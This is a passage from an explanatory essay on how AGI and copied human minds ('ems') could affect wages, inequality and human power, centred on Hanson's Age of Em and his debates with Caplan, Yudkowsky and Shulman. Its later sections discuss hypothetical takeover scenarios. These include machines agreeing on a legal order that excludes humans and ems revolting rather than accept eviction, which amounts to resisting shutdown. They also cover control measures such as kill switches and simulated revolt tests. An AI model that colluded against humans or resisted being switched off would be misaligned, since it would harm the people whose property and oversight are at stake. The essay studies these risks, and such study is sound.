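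Restrepo reached the most optimistic conclusion about wages. He divided work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy and food, and supplementary work, which need not, such as hospitality and the arts. He argued that machines would eventually do all the bottleneck work. A worker would then earn at most the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Wages would therefore stop growing with the economy, but he thought average wages would be higher than before AGI.

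He argues for this with a thought experiment in which a small group of typical workers moves to a zone without AGI. They work there exactly as people did before AGI, and produce as much as they used to. If this were more than they added to output outside the zone, a competitive economy would already have moved them there. So workers as a group must add at least as much outside the zone, and must earn at least as much, as they did before AGI. The argument covers only total wages, and a worker whose skill suddenly stops being scarce can still take a large pay cut. If computing power is the main limit on automation, wages change gradually, but if the limit is knowing how to automate a task, they can drop overnight.

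The zone works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers also need land, they must compete with the AGI economy for it, and Restrepo accepted that his proof fails in that case. The proof also fails in Hanson's model, because the model's exponents add up to only 0.77, which has the same effect as including another input in fixed supply.

### Scarce land

In a 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel first asked what would still be scarce in an automated economy, since that is where income would go. Barnett (2025) had argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, that land and energy would be scarce in the long run. Investors can build more machines and factories, but not more land. As the number of workers grows, each one has less land to work with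 and adds less to output, which is why farming societies stayed poor for thousands of years.

Better technology has made up for scarce land since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thought AGI might raise wages for many years. But he did not think technology could improve forever. Even at 1 percent growth a year, productivity would multiply by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, adding machine workers pushes wages down towards the cost of running a machine. People might then be unable to afford food, because the land that grows it would be worth more as a site for computers.

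Barnett put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The physical limits he described are a long way off, so they give little support to the 20-year estimate. For the near term, he argued instead that computer chips would multiply much faster than railways, factories and other equipment that workers need, leaving that equipment scarce. The shortage might not last, since machine workers could also build railways and factories.

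Barnett also answered the common claim that comparative advantage protects workers. According to this principle, people can always gain by specialising in what they are least bad at and trading for the rest, even with a partner who is better at everything. He accepted this but pointed out that the principle guarantees only some gain from trade, not a minimum wage. A person could have a comparative advantage in a job that does not pay enough to buy food.

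Natural resources do little to limit growth today. Trammell and Korinek noted that they account for less than 5 percent of total income, and that sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth as people use. But a fixed resource such as land could push wages down long before it stopped the economy from growing. In the gentlest of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages rose forever, but when they added a fixed resource that received 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about ten years. By year 25, workers were no longer scarcer than machines.

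### Who owns the machines?

Wages can fall without living standards falling. Barnett said so in his article, and it is the main point of *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay he later published with two colleagues on the website of their company, Mechanize. They predicted that wages would collapse but most people would be much better off, because wages are only one source of income. Hanson predicted the same for the household that owns capital. Whether this comes true for most people depends on how many own enough capital or receive income from those who do.

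Many people own very little. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by Trammell and Patel, reported that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42 percent owned no company shares. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel did not expect to gain much from automation, because a typical family house does not help produce computers, robots or energy.

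The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth, at about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

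Inequality could also keep growing. In the past, when rich people built up capital, they made each worker more valuable, so wages rose. The return on capital fell, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them. Once robots can do the work without people, this correction stops. Rich people also tend to save more of their income, and they can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive.

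Hanson's assumption that humans keep a fixed share of capital could therefore be true of humanity as a whole but not of most people. Trammell and Patel thought that only a high and progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality, and that the tax would need international agreement because robot factories could operate almost anywhere. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an investor who sends all new investment to a country with lower taxes needs about a decade to move a substantial share of their capital there, but at 100 percent they need only a year. A capital tax would also slow growth more than it does today, because growth would depend directly on how much people save. But governments would no longer need to let people keep a large share of their income as a reward for hard work.

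## How would copied human minds come to run the economy?

Copied minds would come to run the economy through ordinary borrowing and hiring, because each new copy would pay for itself. Hanson's wage model shows what happens to pay once machine workers are cheap, but it doesn't explain why the workers would accept so little. If they are ems, they remember being human, and some may be able to refuse. During his first Christmas holiday as a graduate student, Hanson worked out why enough of them would agree, as he recalled in *The Age of Em*, a Future Thinkers podcast interview. He published the argument in 1994 as *If Uploads Come First*, then mostly put it aside for twenty years.

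### The lawyer and her copies

Hanson imagined an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with only her memories and training. For simplicity, Hanson first assumed that she is indifferent to whether more people like her exist. She then only has to ask whether the copy would find its life worth living, which it would if its wages covered some minimum standard of living.

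If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can start life in debt. A lender pays for its computer brain and body, and the copy repays the loan out of its wages. Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that the lawyer thinks life is worth living on $20,000, and that repayments come to $10,000 a year. The copy would have $70,000 a year to spare, and the next copy would have nearly as much. Each new copy lowers lawyers' wages a little, and copying stops only when they fall to about $30,000.

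That figure would also depend on whether the lawyer enjoys the company of her copies or resents competing with them for work. But her feelings matter little if another em would accept less. If a second lawyer would live on $5,000 and can borrow on the same terms, copies of her will bring the wage down to $15,000. Pay therefore falls to about the lowest wage that any one capable em will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one person.

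Only a few ems need to be willing, but there must be enough of them that they cannot agree to keep wages high. Hanson thought some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make. A family without close rivals could then stay well paid, much as a software company charges far more for a program than another copy costs to produce. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expected almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once ems of 1,000 different people are competing for jobs and engineers have 1,000 useful ways of adjusting them.

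Ems would also move into trades none of them had worked in. If a trade paid enough to cover an em's living and training costs, a lender could finance one copy's training, and then many copies of the trained worker. Hanson expected cleaners and caretakers to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early ems would have poor bodies or none. He also thought that a family of near-identical workers might do badly in creative trades, but that in contract law a large number of standardised workers could build up a valuable reputation.

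A government could ban copying, but Hanson expected some other country to allow it, or people to do it in secret. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit conference on advanced AI, Hanson (2012) argued that only a draconian worldwide intervention could stop wages from falling. His forecast therefore depends on weak regulation. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said he was describing what the world would probably be like "if we did the least to avoid it".

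### Selecting the willing

Hanson acknowledged that few of the people today who could become productive ems would work for a subsistence wage. If everyone's values stayed the same, the growth in copies would stop early. But he expected typical values to change, because the people who agreed to be copied would soon make up most of the population.

A small minority of humans could also eventually outnumber everyone else by having large families. Hanson's example was the Hutterites, an American religious group who had averaged nine children per family for a century. But this would take many generations, and children do not always want what their parents wanted. An em's copy starts with exactly the same values as the original, and because it is already an adult, it can begin work and agree to further copies immediately.

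Lenders would speed up the process. To be repaid, they would look for capable people with what Hanson called the most "extreme and pliable" values, who would work hard for little pay and still be glad to exist. Most copied minds could then descend from a handful of these people.

Hanson expected this selection to favour families whose habits brought the highest long-term return, whether they spent their money on copies, new skills or rest. An em who made copies just because she liked having them around would have a large family at first, but the copies would earn too little to pay for further growth. An em who was too reluctant to copy herself would also lose ground. Ems would give up luxuries that did not make them more productive, but would not become as poor as possible.

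Attitudes to death would change for the same reason. Hanson described a gamble in which a copy will probably run out of money and lose its brain and body, but has a small chance of a very large profit. An em who sees the loss of that copy as a death will turn the gamble down. Another em might see it as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since she would lose only the copy's experiences after it split off. If she takes the gamble and the odds are good enough, her family will grow faster.

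Hanson returned to the party in his talk on the book. He imagined a guest who takes a drug at the start of the evening and will remember nothing of the party the next day. Towards the end, the guest could panic at being about to die, or could think, "I won't remember this." Hanson predicted that ems would take the second attitude because a competitive world would select for it, though he did not claim that it was philosophically correct. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, quotes him as writing that "when life is cheap, death can be cheap as well", to which the reviewer responded, "Really?"

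Hanson's argument supports his forecast of low wages better than his forecasts of what ems would be like. Wages fall whenever enough capable ems will work for less, whatever their other traits, but it is much harder to know which of those traits productive ems would have. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson considered a world of trillions of copies of a few very docile people. In the book, typical ems are as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He combined the two ideas in an interview with the writer Andy Fitch. According to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson thought that big organisations already reward talented people for fitting in, and that an em economy would do so even more.

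### The society in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's 2016 book describes a society built on copied human minds, which he called ems. He assumed engineers could copy an em, erase it or change its speed, but could make only small adjustments to its mind. He skipped the transition and described the period after it, when he expected people to be used to their new world and easier to predict. He put the chance that the whole picture is accurate at less than one in a thousand.

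Hanson's main figures have changed little between presentations. The table compares those in the book with those in the 2012 talk, the talk on the book and an interview by Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*.

| | The book | Talks and interview |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the economy to double | a few weeks; one month as a working figure | a month, a week or even less (2012); a month (talk on the book) |
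| Length of the era by human clocks | a year or two | a year or two (talk on the book, Klein) |
| People whose copies do most of the work | the 1,000 most productive | about 300 (2012); a few hundred (talk on the book, Klein) |
| Typical speed | 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 times human speed (Klein) |
| Working life, as the em experiences it | up to a few centuries | about a century (talk on the book, Klein) |

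Versions of the scenario differ most in how many people are copied, but in each one, copies of a tiny part of humanity make up nearly the whole workforce. In 1994, Hanson suggested that the first few dozen people copied might fill almost every kind of job. Hanson (2026) was still speaking on the scenario ten years after the book, in *The Age of EM*, a talk at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

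Hanson based his estimate of an economic doubling time of about a month on the history of growth modes and on how quickly factories could copy themselves once they could also build their own workers. He cited a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, the printer could do so in about five weeks.

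Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, called this the book's "single craziest claim". In his Econlib review, he pointed to bottlenecks much like those Hanson had listed in 1998, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have made the same argument before farming and before industry. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that an economy doubling every month has to overcome new bottlenecks faster and faster.

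The printer example shows only how fast an economy might grow if nothing else slowed it down. But ems could displace human workers without such rapid growth. In Hanson's history, earlier eras lasted between seven and sixteen doublings. An em era of that length would last roughly a year if the economy doubled every month, which is close to his estimate, or seven to sixteen years if it doubled every year. With yearly doubling, ems would still do nearly all the work, but people would have longer to react. Hanson did not predict what would come after the em era. He told Klein that it would be "something else", which both humans and retired ems would care about a great deal.

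### Minds at different speeds

An em's speed depends on its hardware. Hanson expected the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. For an em running at the typical speed of 1,000 times human, an economy that doubles every month would double about every 83 years of experienced time, so growth would feel slower than it does to people now.

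Running ems at higher speeds would change how firms work. In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a company of 341 people in which each boss has four direct subordinates. The top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend much of their time in meetings with one another. One em running 21 times faster could do all their jobs without the meetings. Hanson therefore expected bosses to run faster than their staff and firms to be larger than they are today.

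He also expected ems to live in a few very dense cities. Two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals between their computers arrive faster than either of them can react. At 16 times human speed, their computers can be up to 1,000 kilometres apart, but at 1,000 times human speed the limit is about 15 kilometres. Ems in virtual offices also wouldn't need to commute, so traffic would no longer limit a city's size. Pipes for cooling the computers would fill about half of a city's volume. Humans would live elsewhere, partly because they could not afford the rents.

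Most of the work would fall to short-lived copies, which Hanson called spurs. A copied mind, or em, makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires when its task is finished. Since spurs need no evenings or holidays, they cost a half to a third as much as ordinary workers. Hanson's example was a plumber whose employer makes a thousand copies of him every morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one returns to ordinary life afterwards. The plumber therefore remembers working only two hours a day for the last twenty years, although he and his copies spend about 99 percent of their combined time working.

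Copying one person at a time would cause trouble between friends and colleagues, because everything a spur has heard is lost when it ends. Hanson proposed copying whole teams, whose members would work together and then end or retire together. This would help the most productive firms expand quickly, since they could copy a successful team instead of hiring and training another.

### What humans lose

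Hanson's 1994 phrase "a rich but marginalized lineage" covers several losses that would not all happen at the same time.

Humans would lose their jobs first. In Hanson's talk on the book, they "must retire all at once", apart from those who can still find work serving other humans. According to the book, people with no property, charity or government support "are likely to starve". Hanson recommended insurance or sharing arrangements, which he noted societies have only sometimes provided. He told Klein that the change might take only five years once it began, so people should prepare before there were clear signs of it.

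Humans would also become a tiny minority even if their numbers didn't fall. Eight billion humans alongside one trillion ems would be less than 1 percent of the population, and Hanson usually spoke of trillions of ems.

Humans' share of wealth would shrink more slowly. They would at first own everything the em economy grows from, so as a group they could become very rich. But in a passage that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson wrote that humans would choose worse investments than ems and spend more of their investment income. Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth and ems with the rest. Ems reinvest all their returns, so their wealth doubles every month. Humans spend a third of theirs, so their wealth doubles every six weeks. Humans would lose their majority in less than ten months. After two years they would be about 65,000 times richer than at the start but would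 own only about 3 percent of the total.

Humans probably would not spend so much. Hanson himself argued in 1994 that the high interest rates of a fast economy would tempt slow people to save. Someone whose wealth has grown several hundredfold in a year would also find it hard to spend a third of the returns. The human share might therefore fall much more slowly than in this example, especially if people could hire ems to invest for them.

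Humans would lose political power for two reasons, speed and numbers. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson predicted that organisations would put fast machine minds in key positions, sidelining slow human committees and regulators. To an em running at the typical speed, a month's wait for a human regulator to approve a building would feel like 83 years, and a two-hour committee meeting like almost twelve weeks. A parliament elected for four years at the start of the em era would still be sitting when the era ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point, summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, that it is hard to imagine slow humans keeping such a fast-growing economy going.

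Hanson also concluded that giving each copied mind, or em, one vote would work badly, because a candidate could win an election by paying for more copies of her supporters. Running them slowly would make this very cheap, since an em at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much to run. He thought it might be feasible to weight votes by speed, so that a thousand slow copies counted for no more than one fast one, but this would require intrusive monitoring of every em's speed.

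If humans voted in the same elections as ems, the copied minds, they would have little power. With equal votes, humans would be outnumbered more than a hundred to one. If votes were weighted by speed, each human would also have only a thousandth of a typical em's vote. In *Ideas wanted*, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute asked how much of democracy could and should survive in such a world. Humans might keep their own governments outside the em cities, but would have little say over the cities themselves, where nearly everything would happen.

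### Are the owners in charge?

Caplan thought Hanson was misusing the word "marginalized". In his review for Econlib, he asked readers to suppose that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets. He argued that nobody would call them marginalized, even if none of them ran a company, because they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". On this view, ems would dominate humans no more than a firm's workers dominate its shareholders. In his later reply, Caplan asked whether it makes sense to feel sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they do not assemble the cars.

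Hanson compared humans in the em world to farmers, who he told Fitch had been pushed to the margins by industry and no longer had the best land, high status or much say in how the world was run. In his response to Caplan, he accepted that humans could "for a while" own most of the em world and decide how to spend its spare resources. He said he had called humans marginalised because people at his talks had complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, though the farmers in his comparison had lost more than their central role. In a comment under Caplan's review, he also questioned whether ownership brings control, asking how much control stockholders have over public companies today.

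Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate income, ownership and political decisions. Caplan is right about income, at least for humans who own property. Wages in the em world are close to the cost of hardware and utilities, so much of what an em earns goes to the suppliers of both. At first, most of these suppliers would be firms owned by humans. People could lose every job and still receive most of the income left after ems paid their running costs.

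He is also right about ownership at the start, but how long human ownership lasts depends on whether ems can own things. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan assumed that they could not: "Humans own ems, ems own nothing." Humans would then hold all the wealth however badly they invested it. Hanson objects in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that this requires every em to remain a slave forever. If ems can save, the human share could fall below half within the era. A few ems might become extremely rich, because they need not die and could keep building their fortunes. In 2012, Hanson projected that the richest individual would own 3 percent of the world's wealth, compared with 0.02 percent at the time.

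Caplan's case is weakest on political decisions. General Motors' shareholders think as fast as its managers, and they can replace the board, sue in courts run by people like themselves, and vote for the governments that write company law. If the managers were ems running a thousand times faster than humans, a human who voted at a shareholders' meeting once a year would be voting once every thousand years of the managers' experience. Caplan compared human owners to chief executives, who control their firms without following every detail. But a chief executive can usually find out about a mistake in time to correct it. Human owners would have to trust fast ems to watch the other ems for them.

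Caplan trusted copied minds, or ems, because he expected people to copy only the most "robot-like" workers, humble workaholics who would serve their employers without complaint. *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson's summary of the dispute, gives Caplan's explanation. Neither most people nor the law would see ems as human, so those who made the first ems could choose both the brains and the conditions in which the copies woke up. Hanson replied that the first scans would probably destroy the original brain. Unless people were scanned against their will, the first ems would have to come from volunteers who saw ems as human and expected decent treatment. He also saw little reason to expect widespread slavery, since owning a worker brings almost no extra profit when free workers already accept subsistence wages.

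The two economists tested how much depends on this question. Caplan had estimated that if ems were robot-like slaves, at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan revised his estimate to 80 percent. From the same comments, Hanson counted disagreement with 63 percent of his claims, or 31 percent when he excluded those that depended on ems being robot-like. About half of the disagreements he counted therefore came from a single assumption about what ems would be like, though neither figure measures the book's accuracy.

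Caplan's claim that humans would be in charge also assumes that the copied human minds, or ems, would be obedient. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he concluded that humans would keep control of politics and business as long as the ems were psychologically robot-like. If the ems were psychologically human, he expected them to turn on the humans, even though humans would still own most of the wealth.

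Humans who own nothing would gain little from ems, even obedient ones. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* responds to Caplan's slogan about Simon and Malthus by arguing that the division would be between capital and labour, not between people and robots. People without property would depend on charity or taxes paid by others, so they would be hurt most if human votes stopped counting.

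## Would machines respect the property and lives of humans?

Hanson thought machines would probably respect the property and lives of humans, because they would need law to keep the peace with one another, and the same law would protect humans. His forecast is benign only if he is right about this. Humans who own shares in a fast-growing economy can get rich without working, but they depend on others to honour their ownership, and in Hanson's scenario nearly everyone in a position to do so would be a machine.

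In IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that the machines might be conscious, have wills of their own, and be selfish or even malevolent.

### Why short people do not kill tall people

In his 1994 essay, Hanson asked what would happen if ems refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital by force. He compared this with two other revolts that could happen but don't. Young people could refuse to repay their student loans or to pay for old people's pensions, and short people could rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. Most societies contain many groups that could take over if their members coordinated. But short people have tall friends, and they know that if they kill the tall people tonight, the blond people might be killed next week.

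Hanson thought violence was more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore wanted ems to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. In a footnote, he extended this advice to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

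The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky in December 2008 contains a more general version of the argument. Hanson gave three reasons why people manage to cooperate with vast numbers of strangers. They dislike risk, they mostly disagree about who gets resources that a fight would destroy, and they have institutions, such as property rights, that enforce deals from which both sides gain. He expected machines to cooperate in the same way. His argument has five steps:

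1. There are many machines with different aims, and none is stronger than all the others together.
2. They need property law to trade, lend and settle disputes without fighting.
3. Humans hold their property under the same law.
4. Taking human property would make every other owner less secure, including the machines.
5. The machines would lose more from this insecurity than they would gain from the property.

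If all five steps are true, most machines have a selfish reason to protect humans. The first step is Hanson's doubt that a single AI project could outgrow the rest, so the argument does not apply to a machine that has already done so. The fifth step compares a gain with a loss, and Hanson did not estimate either.

The gain from confiscation is easier to estimate. In the earlier example, the human share of wealth falls from 90 percent to 3 percent in two years. Ems could make themselves ten times richer by confiscating everything at the start, but would gain only about 3 percent by doing so two years later. The temptation is therefore greatest while humans still run the courts and armies, and it has almost disappeared by the time humans own very little. This helps Hanson's case if humans lose wealth faster than power. However, he also expected organisations to put fast machine minds in key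 positions, which could happen within months. The most dangerous period would then be early in the transition, when ems hold the important jobs and humans still hold most of the wealth.

### How law protects the weak

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay responding to Hanson's claims about law, explains why robbing one group could threaten everyone else. It starts from a world without law, in which the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Everyone would be better off without the constant fighting, but whoever is strongest at the moment gains from stealing. Law ends this when a very large group commits in advance to defending anyone attacked by a smaller group. Even people who cannot defend themselves are then safe, as long as those who hold most of the power in society keep the commitment.

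The essay gives two reasons why the commitment might last, neither of which depends on human nature. First, anyone who wants to break it has to recruit a majority in secret, and each possible recruit has good reason to report the plot. Second, once a majority has robbed one minority, people will expect further raids, and many members of the first majority could be in the next minority.

Human nature may also help protect helpless minorities. Most people would probably refuse to rob them even if they could do it safely, and machines might have no such scruples. To gauge how much these scruples matter, the essay considers people whom a majority might be happy to rob, such as criminals and hated ethnic minorities. It suggests that even they usually do much better than they would without law, though this is an impression and not the result of a study.

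The protection is weakest where an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. Those who want to rob humans would then know who was likely to join them, without organising a plot that others could discover. They would also have less reason to fear being next, because the line would be a natural place for the robbery to stop. The essay therefore recommends a wide range of robots and mixtures of human and robot, with plenty of trade and friendship between them, and warns against separate laws for humans and machines.

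The first ems in Hanson's society would remember having human bodies, and many would have living human relatives. But most ems would live apart from humans in their own cities, and they would think so fast that a month between conversations with a human friend would feel like a lifetime. In 1994, Hanson relied on friendship and shared work to keep the peace, but both would be difficult in the society he later described.

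### Law or values?

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that people should worry less about what future robots want and more about whether they share a workable system of law with humans. He thought both his undergraduates and a group of experts had missed this main point. When he asked the undergraduates what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak ones that were easy to kill and had no values of their own. At a workshop the same week, about two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept very capable robots, but agreed that having the right values was very important.

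Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. People would want to know some of the inhabitants, find work, buy good things cheaply and be safe from theft and murder. Few would look for inhabitants who were short, stupid and sickly, or choose a country by reading a survey of national values. He thought the same standards should apply to robots. While robots are about as capable as people, humans should want them to be productive and law-abiding, as they would want immigrants to be. Once robots are far more capable, humans would be more like retirees choosing a country. They would have few skills to sell, so they would mainly need their hosts to respect their savings.

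A practical advantage of this approach is that checking whether someone has obeyed a law is much easier than finding out what they ultimately want, especially if they are cleverer than the person checking. People who disagree about religion and morality already live under the same laws.

One reader replied that if engineers could make robots obey the law, they could presumably give them other good values too. In Hanson's argument, though, the machines would have their own reasons to enforce the law, so engineers would not need to build in respect for it. Another reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. This reader also thought that fair markets had existed only where someone stopped powerful elites from cheating, and that competition among many AIs might again prevent such cheating. That would work only if, as in the first step of Hanson's argument,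 no machine could overpower the rest.

The comparison with retirement abroad leaves out much of what protects retirees. Their hosts benefit from the money they spend, and their home governments may object if the hosts rob them. In a machine economy, humans would have no stronger government to turn to, and machines that took their savings could spend the money themselves. Hanson also acknowledged that a large number of immigrants might vote to overturn the laws under which the existing population prospers, and in his forecast ems outnumber humans by more than a hundred to one.

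### Could machines agree to leave humans out?

Yudkowsky's objection was that machines could keep the law for themselves and remove humans from it. His argument allows there to be many machines, none of them dominant:

1. Machines as a group can leave humans far behind even if no machine leaves the others behind.
2. They will not care about humans unless their designers succeed in making them care.
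3. Humans would be slow, defenceless and of no use to them.
4. Machines could agree on a legal system that covers all of them and no humans.
5. The new system would protect machines from one another as well as the old one did.

The machines would then gain everything humans owned without giving up the institutions they needed.

Yudkowsky thought a global economy of human beings depends on a sense of honour. He said that police in failed states stop buses and collect bribes from the passengers, whereas truly selfish police would shoot the passengers and take everything. Hanson replied that economists understand perfectly well how selfish individuals can cooperate, and that such individuals might need to spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more. He also asked why machines would have to be completely selfish just because nobody had specifically designed them to be friendly.

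Showing that selfish machines can cooperate does little to support Hanson's position, because Yudkowsky's argument also requires them to cooperate. More importantly, Hanson thought it would be "far from easy" for machines to organise the extermination of humans without damaging the institutions that kept peace among the machines.

Yudkowsky thought conspiring would be easier for machines than for people. He argued that a person cannot watch everyone who might cheat, but an AI could monitor all its investments at once and inspect the source code of its advisers. Hanson himself had suggested that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove their honesty or their commitment to some action. Such inspection would help machines tell a reliable conspirator from an informer. But the authorities could inspect minds too, and any machine that refused would look suspicious. Hanson's last comment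 in the exchange was about how quickly AIs might improve and did not discuss how inspection would affect conspiracies.

The strength of Hanson's argument also depends on how machines would understand the new rule. If they took it to mean that only biological humans lose their rights, the precedent would not threaten any machine. The argument is much stronger if they took it to mean that slow and unproductive minds lose their rights, because most machines would then have something to fear once newer models eventually made them obsolete.

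AI's legal status could affect which of these rules seems more natural. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed that some AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. Without such rights, they argued, humans and powerful AIs could each do better by attacking first, whatever the other side did. Rights would let humans and AIs make many small, profitable deals, which a conflict would end. This is close to Hanson's view but relies more on trade. If human work became worth less than the food a person eats, machines would lose little by ending the deals, and humans would have to rely on the machines' need for stable law.

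Some American lawmakers have moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AIs from owning property. Such laws would help humans keep their wealth, as in Caplan's version of the em economy, where ems own nothing. But they would also leave machines with no property for human law to protect, and would draw a clear legal line between humans and machines, which makes it easier for one side to unite against the other.

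### Would obsolete ems accept eviction?

Even if nobody set out to rob humans, Shulman thought that ordinary competition might lead ems to revolt. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, a guest post in the 2008 debate, he imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice running on Google's computers. When a new programming language replaces the one they specialise in, copies of another em, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so Google evicts them and they stop running.

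The Alices become obsolete together because of how ems would learn. Teaching every copy a new skill would be wasteful, so an investor would pay to train one em and then copy the graduate. Each improvement in training could displace an entire family of copies. Shulman's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Competition keeps most ems at subsistence wages, with no savings.
2. New training regularly makes very large groups of them obsolete.
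3. Those groups face eviction, and most other ems expect to face it eventually.
4. In a revolt, numbers, ability and access to weapons matter more than legal ownership.
5. Ems will therefore seize the owners' capital unless somebody has a reliable way to make them accept their own deaths.
6. Anyone who has such a method could also use it to take over the world with an army of obedient ems.

Human owners lose their capital if the ems revolt. If they obey, humans are at the mercy of whoever controls the ems. Shulman thought the controller could set up a singleton, a single power with effective control of the whole world.

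Hanson replied the next day that ems would not have to be unusually obedient. People with ordinary personalities had lived in poor societies that accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and most of those societies were not totalitarian. He also suggested several practical ways to prevent revolts:

- Fit em bodies with devices that can track them and switch them off when repossession is due.
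- Introduce improved ems gradually, and avoid housing copies that will become obsolete together on nearby hardware.
- Train each family in several trades, so that it can survive the loss of one.
- Hire ems with no history of revolt, including in simulated tests.
- Let other copies of the same em own the hardware and carry out the evictions.

If ems still refused to borrow on these terms, lenders could promise them a retirement, perhaps an endless one in a slow virtual world. This would cost little because slow ems are cheap to run. Not counting storage, a retired Alice running at a thousandth of human speed would cost one-millionth as much as a working Alice running at the typical em speed.

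Hanson expected societies that avoided such promises to have a substantial competitive advantage, but if retirement is this cheap, refusing it would save them almost nothing. The promise would have to outlast the em era, though. To retired Alices running at a thousandth of human speed, a two-year era would seem to last less than 18 hours, and they would soon depend on whatever came next. Like humans, they would need laws that protect slow minds with nothing to sell. Because many working ems would expect to retire and need the same laws, they would have a better reason to respect human property than the comparison with tall people gives them.

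Hanson's historical examples give his argument less support. Societies that killed or starved people who could no longer work did not usually collapse as a result. This may show that ems would accept eviction, but it also shows that a society can keep its laws and institutions while letting unproductive people die, and humans would be the unproductive people in an em economy.

Shulman agreed that Hanson's methods could prevent revolts, and said this confirmed that powerful methods of control would exist. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use them to take over the world. Hanson gave no figure, but answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither practice came close to producing a totalitarian world government. This is a fair reply about those two practices, but no employer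 today can copy an applicant and test the copy in a simulated revolt. Hanson asked for Shulman's full model of how such a government would arise, and Shulman said explaining it would take a number of posts.

Hanson did not directly answer some of Shulman's other points in the 2008 exchange. Shulman argued that the world has fewer independent powers than it used to. In the past, no one could stop new ways of life from spreading, because societies that adopted them outcompeted the rest, but a leading country might now be able to stop competitors from using ems at all. Shulman also argued that rulers have often spared weaker groups because they could tax them or trade with them, and that this reason disappears when people's labour is worth less than the cost of keeping them alive. Hanson's argument about institutions, made two weeks later, offers another possible reason for restraint, but it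 does not show that rulers would still gain from taxing people or trading with them.

### Ems that are too loyal, or too human

Shulman (2010) later argued, in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, that competition could favour groups of related ems who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. An obsolete member would then willingly accept eviction from its hardware. He warned that such groups would be more capable and better coordinated than groups of people, which could make them more likely to override human values.

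They would also weaken the first step of Hanson's argument. Hanson expected copies of at most about a thousand people to do most of the work. If each family acted as a single party, a few hundred parties might hold most of the world's power. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* makes the general point that a takeover would be much easier to organise among three agents with most of the power than among millions. In 2008 Hanson doubted that copies would stay so united, pointing out that twins fight and that people who share an ideology split into factions.

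Caplan feared the opposite, that ems with ordinary human psychology would turn on the first generation of humans they lived alongside. Commenting on a 2016 Econlib post by Caplan, Mark Bahner wrote that it made no sense to build a computer with human prejudice, greed and laziness. Hanson had told him that an em without these traits would not be an em. An accurate copy would also have a person's compassion and friendships, which could make it less willing to rob people.

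Shulman worried that ems would have too few conflicts with each other, and Caplan worried that they would resent their position too much. Hanson's forecast requires ems to be independent enough that they cannot easily unite against humans, but content enough not to revolt.

### What happened to other weak or wealthy groups?

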